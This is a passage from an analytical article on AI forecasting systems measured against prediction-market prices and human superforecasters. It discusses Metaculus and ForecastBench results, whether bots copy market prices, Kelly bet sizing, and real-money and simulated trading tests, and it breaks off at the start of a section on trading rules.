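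The condition fails when traders learn slowly. Suppose that by the later date they have closed a fraction k of the gap between the old price and the true probability. An AI that knew the true probability from the start then has an expected edge of d²(2k − 1). The edge is d² if traders have closed the whole gap and zero if they have closed half. If they have closed less than half, the edge is negative and the AI appears to be worse than the market. If they have closed none of it, the edge is −d², the penalty for disagreeing with the old price.

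A week may be long enough for traders to absorb an inflation report but far too short for them to correct a persistent error such as the long-shot bias. An AI that correctly values a 5-cent contract at 3 cents could look wrong until shortly before the market closes.

The condition also fails if the forecast moves the price. Suppose the price is 50%, which is correct, and an AI publishes a forecast of 60%. If traders follow it and push the price to 57%, the AI's edge measured against the new price is +0.004, although its average edge against real outcomes would be −0.01. Researchers who use later prices should therefore keep forecasts secret until they have recorded the later price, and the AI should not trade in those markets. It would also be sensible to fix the waiting period in advance and check on resolved questions whether prices at that interval were unbiased.

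### Adding information to the price

An AI that forecasts worse than the market can still be useful to someone who already knows the price. Suppose the price is 50% on every question, while the true probability is 60% on half of them and 40% on the rest. An overconfident AI says 80% for the first group and 20% for the second. Its expected edge over the market is −0.03. But someone who starts from the price and moves a third of the way towards the AI's forecast gets the true probability on every question, for an expected edge of +0.01.

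Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, call these two quantities replacement advantage and combination value. The first is the ordinary edge. The second is the most that anyone could gain by adjusting the price to q + λ(p − q), with the best possible λ. That value is

λ = average of (p − q)(x − q) / average of (p − q)².

The numerator is positive when the AI's forecasts tend to be above the price on events that the market prices too low and below it on events that the market prices too high. The AI adds nothing if it copies the price, or if its disagreements with the price are unrelated to the market's errors, in which case λ is zero however often it disagrees.

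The AIA Forecaster is a good test case because Alur and colleagues measured both quantities. Ten independent runs of a language model (OpenAI's o3 by default) each search the news and produce a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements between them and runs further searches to settle them. It replaces the average of the ten only if it has high confidence in its correction. A formula then moves the result away from 50%, because the researchers found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%. They also blocked the main prediction-market websites so that the system could not look up the price.

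On ForecastBench, the system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Alur and colleagues built a harder test from 322 liquid markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The system forecast each outcome at five dates while the market was open, for a total of 1,610 questions. The table shows the Brier scores for this backtest, for the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets and forecasting platforms, and for a small live test. The combination is a weighted average of the AI and market forecasts, with weights fitted to the other questions in the same set.

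| Test | Questions | AIA Forecaster | Market | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 76 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Liquid markets | 1,610 | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Live test | 64 | 0.100 | 0.111 | not reported |

On the liquid markets, the AI's edge was −0.015, with a p-value of 0.057. The p-value assumes that the 1,610 questions are independent, but each group of five shares an outcome, so the true uncertainty is larger. The AI may be about as good as the market or clearly worse, but the result does not support a claim that it is better.

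Averaging the AI's forecast with the market price nevertheless improved on the price alone by about 4%. The best weights were 0.33 for the AI and 0.67 for the price, and the confidence interval for the AI's weight, from 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero. This is decent evidence that the AI had information that the price did not reflect. The main doubt is that the test was a backtest, so a search result could reveal what happened later and make the AI appear to have added information to the price. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked in this way. Removing every suspect response changed the score by less than 1%, but they ran that check on ForecastBench, not on the liquid markets.

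The live test avoids this problem. The system made its forecasts between August 15 and 21, 2025, and the 64 markets had closed by August 26. The AI had an edge of 0.011 over the market, but Alur and colleagues say they cannot distinguish it from zero. Even if the AI's probabilities were exactly right, confirming that edge would take about 290 independent questions as uncertain as these. The markets also all closed within days, so the test provides little evidence about longer forecasts.

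On the ForecastBench questions, the result was the opposite of that in the liquid markets. The AI received 87% of the weight, and mixing in the market made its forecasts slightly worse. With 76 questions, this could be chance, or an AI may have more to add where the outside forecast is weaker.

Tiwari and colleagues tested that idea on 4,974 resolved questions from markets, forecasting platforms and statistical series. The four open-weight models they used, from the gpt-oss and Llama families, had no web search and did not see the outside forecasts. They first recalibrated the outside forecasts using earlier outcomes, so that the models would get no credit for correcting a simple bias. The best single model's Brier score was 25% higher than the recalibrated forecast's. Combining the models with the outside forecast still lowered the outside forecast's score by 3.35% (confidence interval 1.8%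 to 4.9%).

The gain was 0.0037 on play-money Manifold and 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the confidence interval included zero. In the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, the best combination moved an average of about 20% of the way towards the models' forecasts, compared with about 3% in the busiest quarter. These were weak models without access to news, so a current system with search might add more to a busy market. But the forecasts were retrospective, and the researchers cannot rule out that the models had learned some outcomes in training. A later set of 1,173 questions showed a similar gain of 0.0023, but its confidence interval just included zero.

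Live evidence is scarcer and less favourable. Halldórsson (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, collected daily forecasts from six small or older models on 53 Polymarket markets in the summer of 2025. Averaging the models with the price in fixed proportions gave worse results than the price alone. A regression with fitted weights roughly matched the price on the markets used to fit it, but not on markets left out of the fit, which is unsurprising with only 53 markets and seven forecasts to weigh. His tests also compared typical differences in score rather than average ones. This puts any mixture at a disadvantage, because pulling a confident price towards the middle worsens the score slightly on most questions and improves it a lot on the few where the market is badly wrong.

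AI forecasters may have more room to improve on the market price in specialised markets. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied contracts on which words a company's executives will say on an earnings call, and found that combining the market probability with a language model's forecast improved predictions. Success depended heavily on giving the model relevant documents.

Whether the AI sees the price first also matters. When Tiwari and colleagues showed their models the outside forecast, the combination value fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072, presumably because the models moved their forecasts towards the outside one. Someone who wants a second opinion on a market price would therefore do better to get the AI's forecast before showing it the price, then average the two.

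## Live tournaments between AI systems and human forecasters

Most of the evidence on how AI systems compare with skilled human forecasters comes from two live contests, which differ in what they show the AI. Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from the competing bots. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price with each question, or the crowd forecast where there is no trading, so a bot can do fairly well there by repeating that number.

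### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus chooses its Pro Forecasters for their past accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a spring 2026 contest between ten of these Pros and bots, which are AI programs that research questions and submit forecasts on their own. Between January and April, 173 bots received 327 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Metaculus also gave the Pros 100 of these questions, chosen largely at random, and 99 of them produced a usable result. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts or discussion.

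Metaculus pools each side into a team. On a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The bot team's head-to-head score is then

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pro team's probability for what happened).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros forecast 80% and the bots forecast 60%, the bots score −29 if the event happens and +69 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 80%, the bots average −9 over many such questions.

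Metaculus picks the ten bots for the team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did not answer. If it picked the bots with the best scores on the shared questions, their luck on those questions would inflate the team's result.

The table shows the bot team's score in each season with a Pro comparison. To make the scores easier to interpret, the last column gives the forecast that would earn the bots each score if the Pros correctly said 80% on every question.

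| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Equivalent forecast when 80% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 58% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 60% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 51% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 73% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 77% |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. By spring 2026 most of the gap had closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer score, which means that if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the 0.26 points observed 93.5% of the time.

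The teams may still be unequal, because the summer interval in the table, which follows from Wilson's p-value, allows a real deficit of six points, equivalent to saying 64% when 80% is right. The improvement since spring could also easily be luck (p = 0.784). By the same kind of calculation as for market prices, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions with the variation seen in spring, or 17 times as many as the two teams shared. The data do show a large improvement since mid-2025, because the intervals for Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are far apart.

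In spring, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions but were only slightly ahead on average, because the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. More confident forecasts from the Pros would produce this pattern. In the example above, the Pros gain 29 points if the event happens and lose 69 if it doesn't, so they can win most questions and still only break even.

### Individual bots and pooled bots

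The professionals' lead is clearer in the individual rankings. When Metaculus ranked everyone separately on the 99 spring questions, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. According to Wilson, only four did in summer, when Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because, with so many entrants, some will be in the wrong order by luck.

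The bots may do better as a team than as individuals because they work separately and so have more to gain from pooling their forecasts. Each Pro has already seen the other Pros' forecasts, so an individual Pro's forecast already reflects some of the group's knowledge, and taking the median adds less. In spring, the best-qualified bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

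Adding still more bots made the forecasts worse. In summer, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as bad as the selected bot team of 2024. A median protects against a few wild forecasts but not against an error that most of the bots share. Anyone who pools AI forecasts therefore needs a record of which systems have been accurate on resolved questions.

Better models account for part of the progress since 2025. Metaculus runs dozens of bots that use roughly the same prompt, search the news and average five answers, so they differ mainly in their language model. In spring it ran eight models at both standard and high reasoning effort, and high effort scored better for all eight. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 at high effort and 4.6 at standard.

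The plain bots have nevertheless fallen behind specialised systems. One of them won the bot tournament in early 2025 and another came second the following quarter, but in spring 2026 the best plain bot finished 18th. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research tools in parallel and combines repeated forecasts, though its developer's description doesn't establish which of these features matter. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' research, reports that 86% of the prize-winning bots in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. It also reports that a simple statistical recalibration improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in the first half of 2025. Some of the bots' early deficit was therefore probably easy to fix.

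The type of question may matter too. In spring, the bot team trailed on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but led on numerical ones (+3.47). These groups are small, with only nine multiple-choice questions, and bots have an advantage on numerical questions because they can submit a detailed probability curve through software, while a person has to draw one on a screen. When the answer had to be a whole number, some developers used this to put all the probability on whole numbers, which raises the score without requiring any knowledge of the subject. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. Its software also rejects the worst numerical forecasts, so bots avoid the largest penalties.

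Hiding the Pros' forecasts prevents bots from copying them, but both bots and Pros can still look up any Polymarket price for the same event. The results therefore show that bots have come close to professionals when both can use the open internet, on questions that settle within a few months.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the site's most popular tournament for human forecasters. Bots may enter but can't win prizes. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

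In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes how bots gain an advantage in such contests. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from PDFs for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He writes that an AI can do a week's worth of his research in half an hour. He works with Preseen, yet he calls the Cup results "exhibition results" rather than a strict head-to-head test.

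His caution is justified, because the winner of any open contest is partly lucky and the human entrants are volunteers who may not have time to research every question. But on August 20, with the Cup still running, the bots laertes, cassi and manticAI were first, fourth and fifth, and all three had done well in Metaculus' spring bot tournament. Two of them had also qualified for the team that faced the Pros. Their repeated success on new questions is better evidence of skill than one Cup victory.

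### How ForecastBench scores its entrants

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench. The institute's president is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who coined the term "superforecaster". Half of the benchmark's questions are dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics such as share prices and interest rates. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so only some of them have real-money prices.

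ForecastBench reports results on an index that runs from 50, for someone who always answers 50%, to 100, for perfect foresight. The index is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that as of autumn 2026 the superforecasters scored 68.9 overall, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose language models a little over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9.

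The difficulty adjustment is necessary because the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. The superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, while new AI systems continue to be added and answer new questions.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best system, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, collects recent news, has several models forecast, and uses another model to analyse their reasoning before producing a final forecast. The one-sided p-value for the comparison was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

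A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind them by chance 41% of the time. That fits parity well. The other three results fit less well, because a modest real deficit would also often produce a p-value of 0.15. A system can easily be "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters when the comparison has wide margins of error. The institute says that the overlapping intervals support parity better than AI superiority.

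Cassi was the first system with a named developer to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which form one half of the benchmark. The institute considers this significant because such questions often call for judgment about one-off events. On dataset questions, the other half, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. Early rankings there can change. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

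### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It raises several objections in that article and in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, and these deserve an answer on their merits.

The superforecasters' results date from 2024. Superforecasters have presumably not become worse since then, so the age of their forecasts matters mainly because the institute has to compare scores from different questions. On market questions, it measures everyone against the market, which works if the market was as easy to beat in 2024 as it is now. Nobody has shown which way the comparison is biased, but if markets have since become more accurate, an AI in 2026 faces a harder test than the superforecasters did, and the comparison understates its ability.

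Good Judgment also says that the human forecasters had to answer many questions in little time, mostly alone and with little opportunity to update, although research from Tetlock's earlier project found that teams outperform individuals. It estimates that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas its clients get at least 16, who work together and revise their forecasts. This is a strong objection to any claim that AI has matched the best that people can do, but a weaker one to the narrower claim about ForecastBench, since the median of eight good forecasters is already better than most of them individually. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected instead that comparing one AI with the median of a crowd is unfair to the AI. The leading AI systems now combine several models, which answers much of that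 complaint.

The type of question is another concern. Good Judgment considers one of the institute's example market questions, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, a dataset question "in market clothing". Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. The format of the dataset questions is also public now, so developers can practise on them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. Good Judgment says it has not found AI equal to its superforecasters in client work, though it concedes that the sample is small.

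The reply also cited Metaculus, whose Pros had won every comparison published by then, usually by a large margin. That argument is now out of date because the spring and summer 2026 seasons were near-ties. Metaculus published the spring result in September and the summer result in December.

The most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. The institute found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the market prices in its prompt. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Good Judgment suspects that other entrants look up live prices when they submit.

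A high correlation alone would not prove copying, because half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any two competent forecasters will mostly agree. The exact matches and the tiny median deviation are stronger evidence of copying, but they concern GPT-4.5 and do not show how Cassi's system works.

### Federal Reserve decisions

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and Good Judgment's superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, a subject with good market prices. The test was a backtest, with controls on the model's knowledge cutoff to keep out later information. Good Judgment reports that the AI matched the market, and that the newspaper concluded the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong. Harford also says that AI systems did no better or worse than the market.

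The AI's explanations suggest why it tied. It wrote before the April 2026 meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it named Polymarket and a tool based on futures prices as starting points. A system that starts from the market's probability and changes it slightly will score about the same as the market, whether or not it understands monetary policy.

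Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were 100% sure of a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed cut rates, but the superforecasters' advantage on that question was small. A forecast of 92% has a squared error of 0.0064, so they beat the market by less than 0.01. If the Fed had held rates, they would have received the worst possible score of 1.

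The Fed decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covered only about 14 meetings. The market also leaves little room for improvement near a decision. Diercks and colleagues found that the outcome with the highest probability on Kalshi the day before each meeting occurred every time in their data. The test was therefore very unlikely to reveal an edge for the AI, even if one existed.

### What a copied price would score

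ForecastBench has far more questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, examines 423,396 forecasts on the benchmark's resolved market questions and uses its scoring rule to work out how well a forecaster would score by copying the market.

For each market question, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the market's own squared error on the day when forecasts are due. It subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error. The average result is the forecaster's edge over the market with the sign reversed. To turn it into an index, ForecastBench adds a constant C, the market's average Brier score over all the market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026:

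index = 100 × (1 − √(C − edge)).

A forecaster who submits the market price from the due date has an edge of zero and an index of 72.3. The price in the prompt is ten days older, and its Brier score is 0.0076 worse. Submitting that price gives an index of 70.93, which is the price-copying score on ForecastBench.

The next table puts the main results on both scales. The edges of the baseline models are calculated from their index scores.

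| Forecast | Edge over the due-date price | Market-question index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | +0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | +0.017 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price shown | −0.008 | 70.9 |
| Baseline models, price shown | −0.025 | 68.1 |
| Baseline models, price hidden | −0.158 | 51.5 |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which the institute runs its own baseline models, which lack the tools of the tournament entries, on identical questions with and without the price in the prompt. Without the price, the models scored barely above 50, the score for always forecasting 50%. Adding the price raised their scores by a median of about 16 points and improved 29 of 30 runs. They still scored lower than they would have by copying the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average. Nearly all of the apparent forecasting skill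 in the 68.1 score came from the price in the prompt.

Most entrants have the same problem. About three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below 70.93. Some top-30 entries also stay very close to the market. One of them, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. As Dominus says, this closeness doesn't show how an entry made its forecasts, because outside developers don't publish their prompts and a good independent forecast may be close to a good price.

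The superforecasters were also given the market price. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their score of 75.6 therefore also measures how much they improved on the market price.

The formula also explains a confusing change in the published scores. In April, Good Judgment cited the superforecasters' lead over the nearest AI on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their edge was still 0.017. The constant C had risen by 37% as harder questions entered the pool, which lowered the index for the same edge. Index scores from different dates are therefore not comparable, and the edge is the safer number to quote.

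### Correcting for 527 tests

Dominus next tested which entrants had a real edge over the market. For each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, he randomly resampled the questions 2,000 times and checked how often the average edge changed sign.

Running so many tests creates false winners. With the usual 95% interval, an entrant exactly as good as the market has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. Of the 527 entries, 437 were significantly worse than the market before any correction. If all the remaining 90 were as good as the market, about two would appear significantly better by luck alone. Two did, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017).

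Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false discoveries to an average of 5% of all discoveries. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 0.05 × rank / 527. The largest p-value that falls below its own threshold counts as a discovery, and so do all the smaller ones. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 was far above the first threshold, 0.000095, and the superforecasters' 0.017 was far above the second, 0.00019. No other entry changed the result. After correction, no entrant was significantly better than the market, while 442 were significantly worse.

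These tests use the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The due-date price is the right standard for measuring an edge over the market, but it is harder to beat than the price in the prompt. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the price they were shown and still lost to the due-date price.

The absence of a proven winner is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Correcting for 527 tests makes any one real edge hard to confirm. With 2,000 redraws, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.0005, so a single outstanding entrant would have had to beat the market in every redraw to pass. The result is consistent both with Cassi being no better than the market and with Cassi having a modest edge that the data cannot yet confirm.

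Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for Cassi and the superforecasters still deserve attention because other people had singled out both before his analysis. This argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the beginning as a comparison group. The institute singled out Cassi in July because it was at the top of the leaderboard, and Cassi's August score still includes the questions that put it there. However, the superforecasters' edge comes from only 57 questions, all answered in a single round, and the same events may have determined the answers to several of them.

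### Parity without a proven edge

The parity finding and the reanalysis are consistent. The institute compared Cassi with the superforecasters, while Dominus compared each of them with the market. Two forecasters who both submitted the market price on every question would perform equally, and neither would have an edge over the market. Cassi's edge is 0.005 larger than the superforecasters', but each edge has a margin of error of more than 0.015, so the difference is far too small to tell them apart. Both edges are probably positive.

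Many of ForecastBench's "market" questions have no real money behind them. Tiwari and colleagues found that language models added much more to Manifold's prices than to Polymarket's, so an AI that beats ForecastBench's mix of markets may still have nothing to add on a busy exchange. Dominus also found that entrants did best relative to the market on questions where the market was least certain. Half the questions have prices near 0 or 100%, so the average score hides much of any skill on questions whose outcome is still in doubt.

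Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. There is reasonably good evidence that specialised systems equal the best people on short questions. There is also evidence that AI forecasters beat them in individual contests such as the Cup, but not yet that they do so in general.

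Even if AI systems clearly matched human forecasters, the forecasts could still be wrong, because people and AI can share a bias. Alexander says, for example, that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI year after year. He counts among their misses a forecast, made in the summer of 2026, that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. One surprise at 5% would mean little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest bias, and comparing people with AI cannot reveal a bias they share.

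The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was still gathering forecasts. It does not appear to have published results by early December. New human forecasts on current questions would avoid the need to compare scores across two years, but they would not settle the argument about copying if everyone again sees the market price first. To settle it, the institute could record each person's and AI system's forecast before and after revealing the price. The first forecast would show what the forecaster knew independently, and the second would show whether the forecaster could improve on the market.

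## Trading profit as a test of AI judgment

An AI earns nothing by agreeing with the market, so trading removes the reward for copying prices without anyone having to hide them. To make a profit, the AI has to disagree with prices and be right often enough. *Prediction Arena* defends its real-money test on these grounds. A winning contract bought at 99 cents is almost no evidence of skill, but a trader who keeps winning with contracts bought at 20 cents probably knows something the market doesn't. Paleka and colleagues also recommend live trading for profit as the final check on a forecasting system.

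A little algebra shows how far the argument holds. As before, p is the AI's forecast, q the market price and x the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose the AI buys contracts in proportion to its disagreement with the market, p − q, where a negative number means buying NO. Its profit on a question is then

(p − q)(x − q) = (edge + (p − q)²) / 2.

An AI with a positive total edge therefore always makes money if it bets this way and pays no fees. But an AI can also make money with a negative edge. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) takes its title from this possibility. The overconfident AI described earlier, which forecasts 80% when the price is 50% and the true probability is 60%, has an expected edge of −0.03 but an expected profit of +0.03, because its forecast and the true probability are both above the price. The average profit is also the numerator in the formula for λ. Profit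 is therefore better evidence that an AI adds information to the price than that it forecasts better than the price.

### Bet size and the Kelly rule

In a hypothetical example, an AI puts $100 into each of four YES contracts. Real traders size their bets differently, and a bad sizing rule can make a good forecaster lose money.

| Event | Price | AI's forecast | Outcome | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
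| Minister resigns | 50 cents | 80% | Yes | +$100 |
| Bank fails | 5 cents | 8% | No | −$100 |
| Port closes | 5 cents | 8% | No | −$100 |
| Treaty collapses | 5 cents | 8% | No | −$100 |

The AI forecast more accurately than the market, with a Brier score of 0.015 compared with the market's 0.064, but it lost $200. It staked the same amount whether it disagreed with the market by three percentage points or thirty.

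The standard remedy is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. A trader who thinks YES too cheap puts this fraction of the account into it:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q).

In the example, the AI would stake 60% of its account on the minister and 3.2% on each long shot. Making the four bets one after another would turn $1,000 into $1,453. The traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model of market prices size their bets by the same rule.

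If the AI gives an event probability p and the market gives it q, a Kelly bet multiplies the account by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that factor is the AI's logarithmic score minus the market's. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that the account grows in the long run only if the AI's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. Without fees, a Kelly trader's balance is therefore another way to score the AI against the market, and luck affects it as much as it affects the logarithmic score.

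The Kelly rule is dangerous when the AI's probabilities are wrong. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that gave an 82% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of March 2026, when a NO contract cost 34.6 cents. The rule would stake 72.5% of the account on that contract. If the market was right and the AI kept making such bets, its account would typically shrink by 42% per bet. Many traders therefore stake only part of the Kelly amount. Staking a quarter of it would reduce the typical loss to about 3% per bet, while preserving about two-fifths of the growth if the AI was right.

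### Costs, speed and choice of market

Even well-sized bets have to cover fees and spreads. An AI that correctly values a 50-cent contract at 53 cents still loses a quarter of a cent on average if it pays 1.5 cents above the midpoint plus Kalshi's old fee of 1.75 cents. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed recorded Kalshi trading and found that careless trading can lose money through transaction costs and bad settlements. Costs also differ between markets, and *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach) found much wider spreads on Polymarket for unlikely outcomes.

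Speed can produce profit without foresight. A program that reads an official statistic a second before other traders do can buy at the old price. Choosing neglected markets can also be profitable and is a useful skill, but an AI that finds mispriced markets on minor questions may be unable to improve on the market price for a major one.

### Six models with real money

*Prediction Arena* gave six models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and the state of its account. It could then search the web, keep notes and trade, with no more than 15% of its account in any one market. On Kalshi, the models could trade only in 29 recurring series of markets. From February 9, they also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange.

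| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Profitable share of settled Kalshi positions | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
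| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0 |

The Kalshi losses are large, but they are mostly evidence about weather markets, such as the day's highest temperature in New York. These markets made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. The models also sold more than half of their positions before settlement, paying the spread again each time, and most models lost money on these early sales on average.

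The ranking of the models is less reliable than the finding that all six lost money. The test version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, so a report published that day could have presented it as an AI that beats the market. Five days later it lost 9% in under six hours, when several related positions settled against it, and it finished down 20%. The paper attributes the differences between models to skill rather than luck, but each model had only one account.

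The paper reports an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. However, its own account figures imply a Kalshi loss of about 11% from February 15 to March 9, so the true gap is probably much smaller than reported.

Part of the gap may come from the freedom to choose markets, and part from Polymarket's prices. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the two. The models also traded about a third as often per week on Polymarket, and one didn't trade at all. An account that stays mostly in cash will have a return near zero whether or not its owner has good judgment. GLM-4.7 lost almost nothing there, although only 10.5% of its settled positions made money. Grok 4.20 lost 1.85%, although 71.4% of its settled positions made money. Comparing return on the money staked would be more informative than comparing account balances.

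Four newer models traded with simulated money for the last three days. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days are too few to mean much, and simulated orders go through even when nobody would have taken the other side.

### Simulated bets at real prices

Researchers can test many more bets if they simulate the trading. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, which collects live forecasts on Kalshi events and calculates what they would have earned. It places a simulated one-dollar bet in every market, on YES if the model's probability is above the price and on NO if it is below. GPT-5 did best of the five models the paper highlights, getting back 94.3 cents per dollar over 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport. Its Brier score was 0.184, slightly better than the market's 0.187.

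This is the invented example on a large scale. Prophet Arena's rule bets a dollar however slightly the model disagrees with the market price, and the model cannot decline to bet. A forecaster that repeated the market price got back 89.9 cents per dollar bet. Most of GPT-5's loss may therefore come from the rule and from trading costs. GPT-5's lead over that forecaster is within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5 had useful information.

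In *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026), seven models could skip markets but had to buy from the offers recorded on Polymarket in February 2026. Five lost between 9% and 25% of the money they staked. Correct trades earn little when the contracts are expensive, so a model can be right more often than another and still earn less. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 75% of its trades and earned 6.2%, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was right on only 62% and earned 17.6%.

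MiMo's profit could easily be due to luck. Cheng and colleagues report a few winning long shots that each returned over 1,000%, and the average return per trade was only 0.02 times its standard deviation. Even over 5,100 trades, about the number of predictions MiMo made, that average is 1.4 standard errors above zero. Profits also shrank as stakes rose towards $1,000 per trade, because the cheapest offers ran out.

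Grady and colleagues used football betting instead, which offers hundreds of similar bets. Five AI models each played the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times, building their own statistical models and betting against real bookmakers' odds. Every AI model lost money on average, with average losses ranging from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made the task harder, but the AI models' probabilities were also less accurate than those implied by the odds. In seven of the 25 runs, the AI model wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it. One run of Kimi K2.5 ended when it accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match.

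Three of the 25 runs (12%) still made a profit. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 33.7% in its best run but lost 66% on average. If a developer ran 20 independent accounts, each with a 12% chance of making a profit, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did.

All these models date from early 2026 or before, and AI forecasters have improved a good deal since. Nobody seems to have published comparable trading results for the models released in autumn 2026.

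### The same forecasts under different rules

Wang and colleagues replayed one AI system's archived Polymarket forecasts under five trading rules, keeping the probabilities and prices the same to isolate the effect of the rules.

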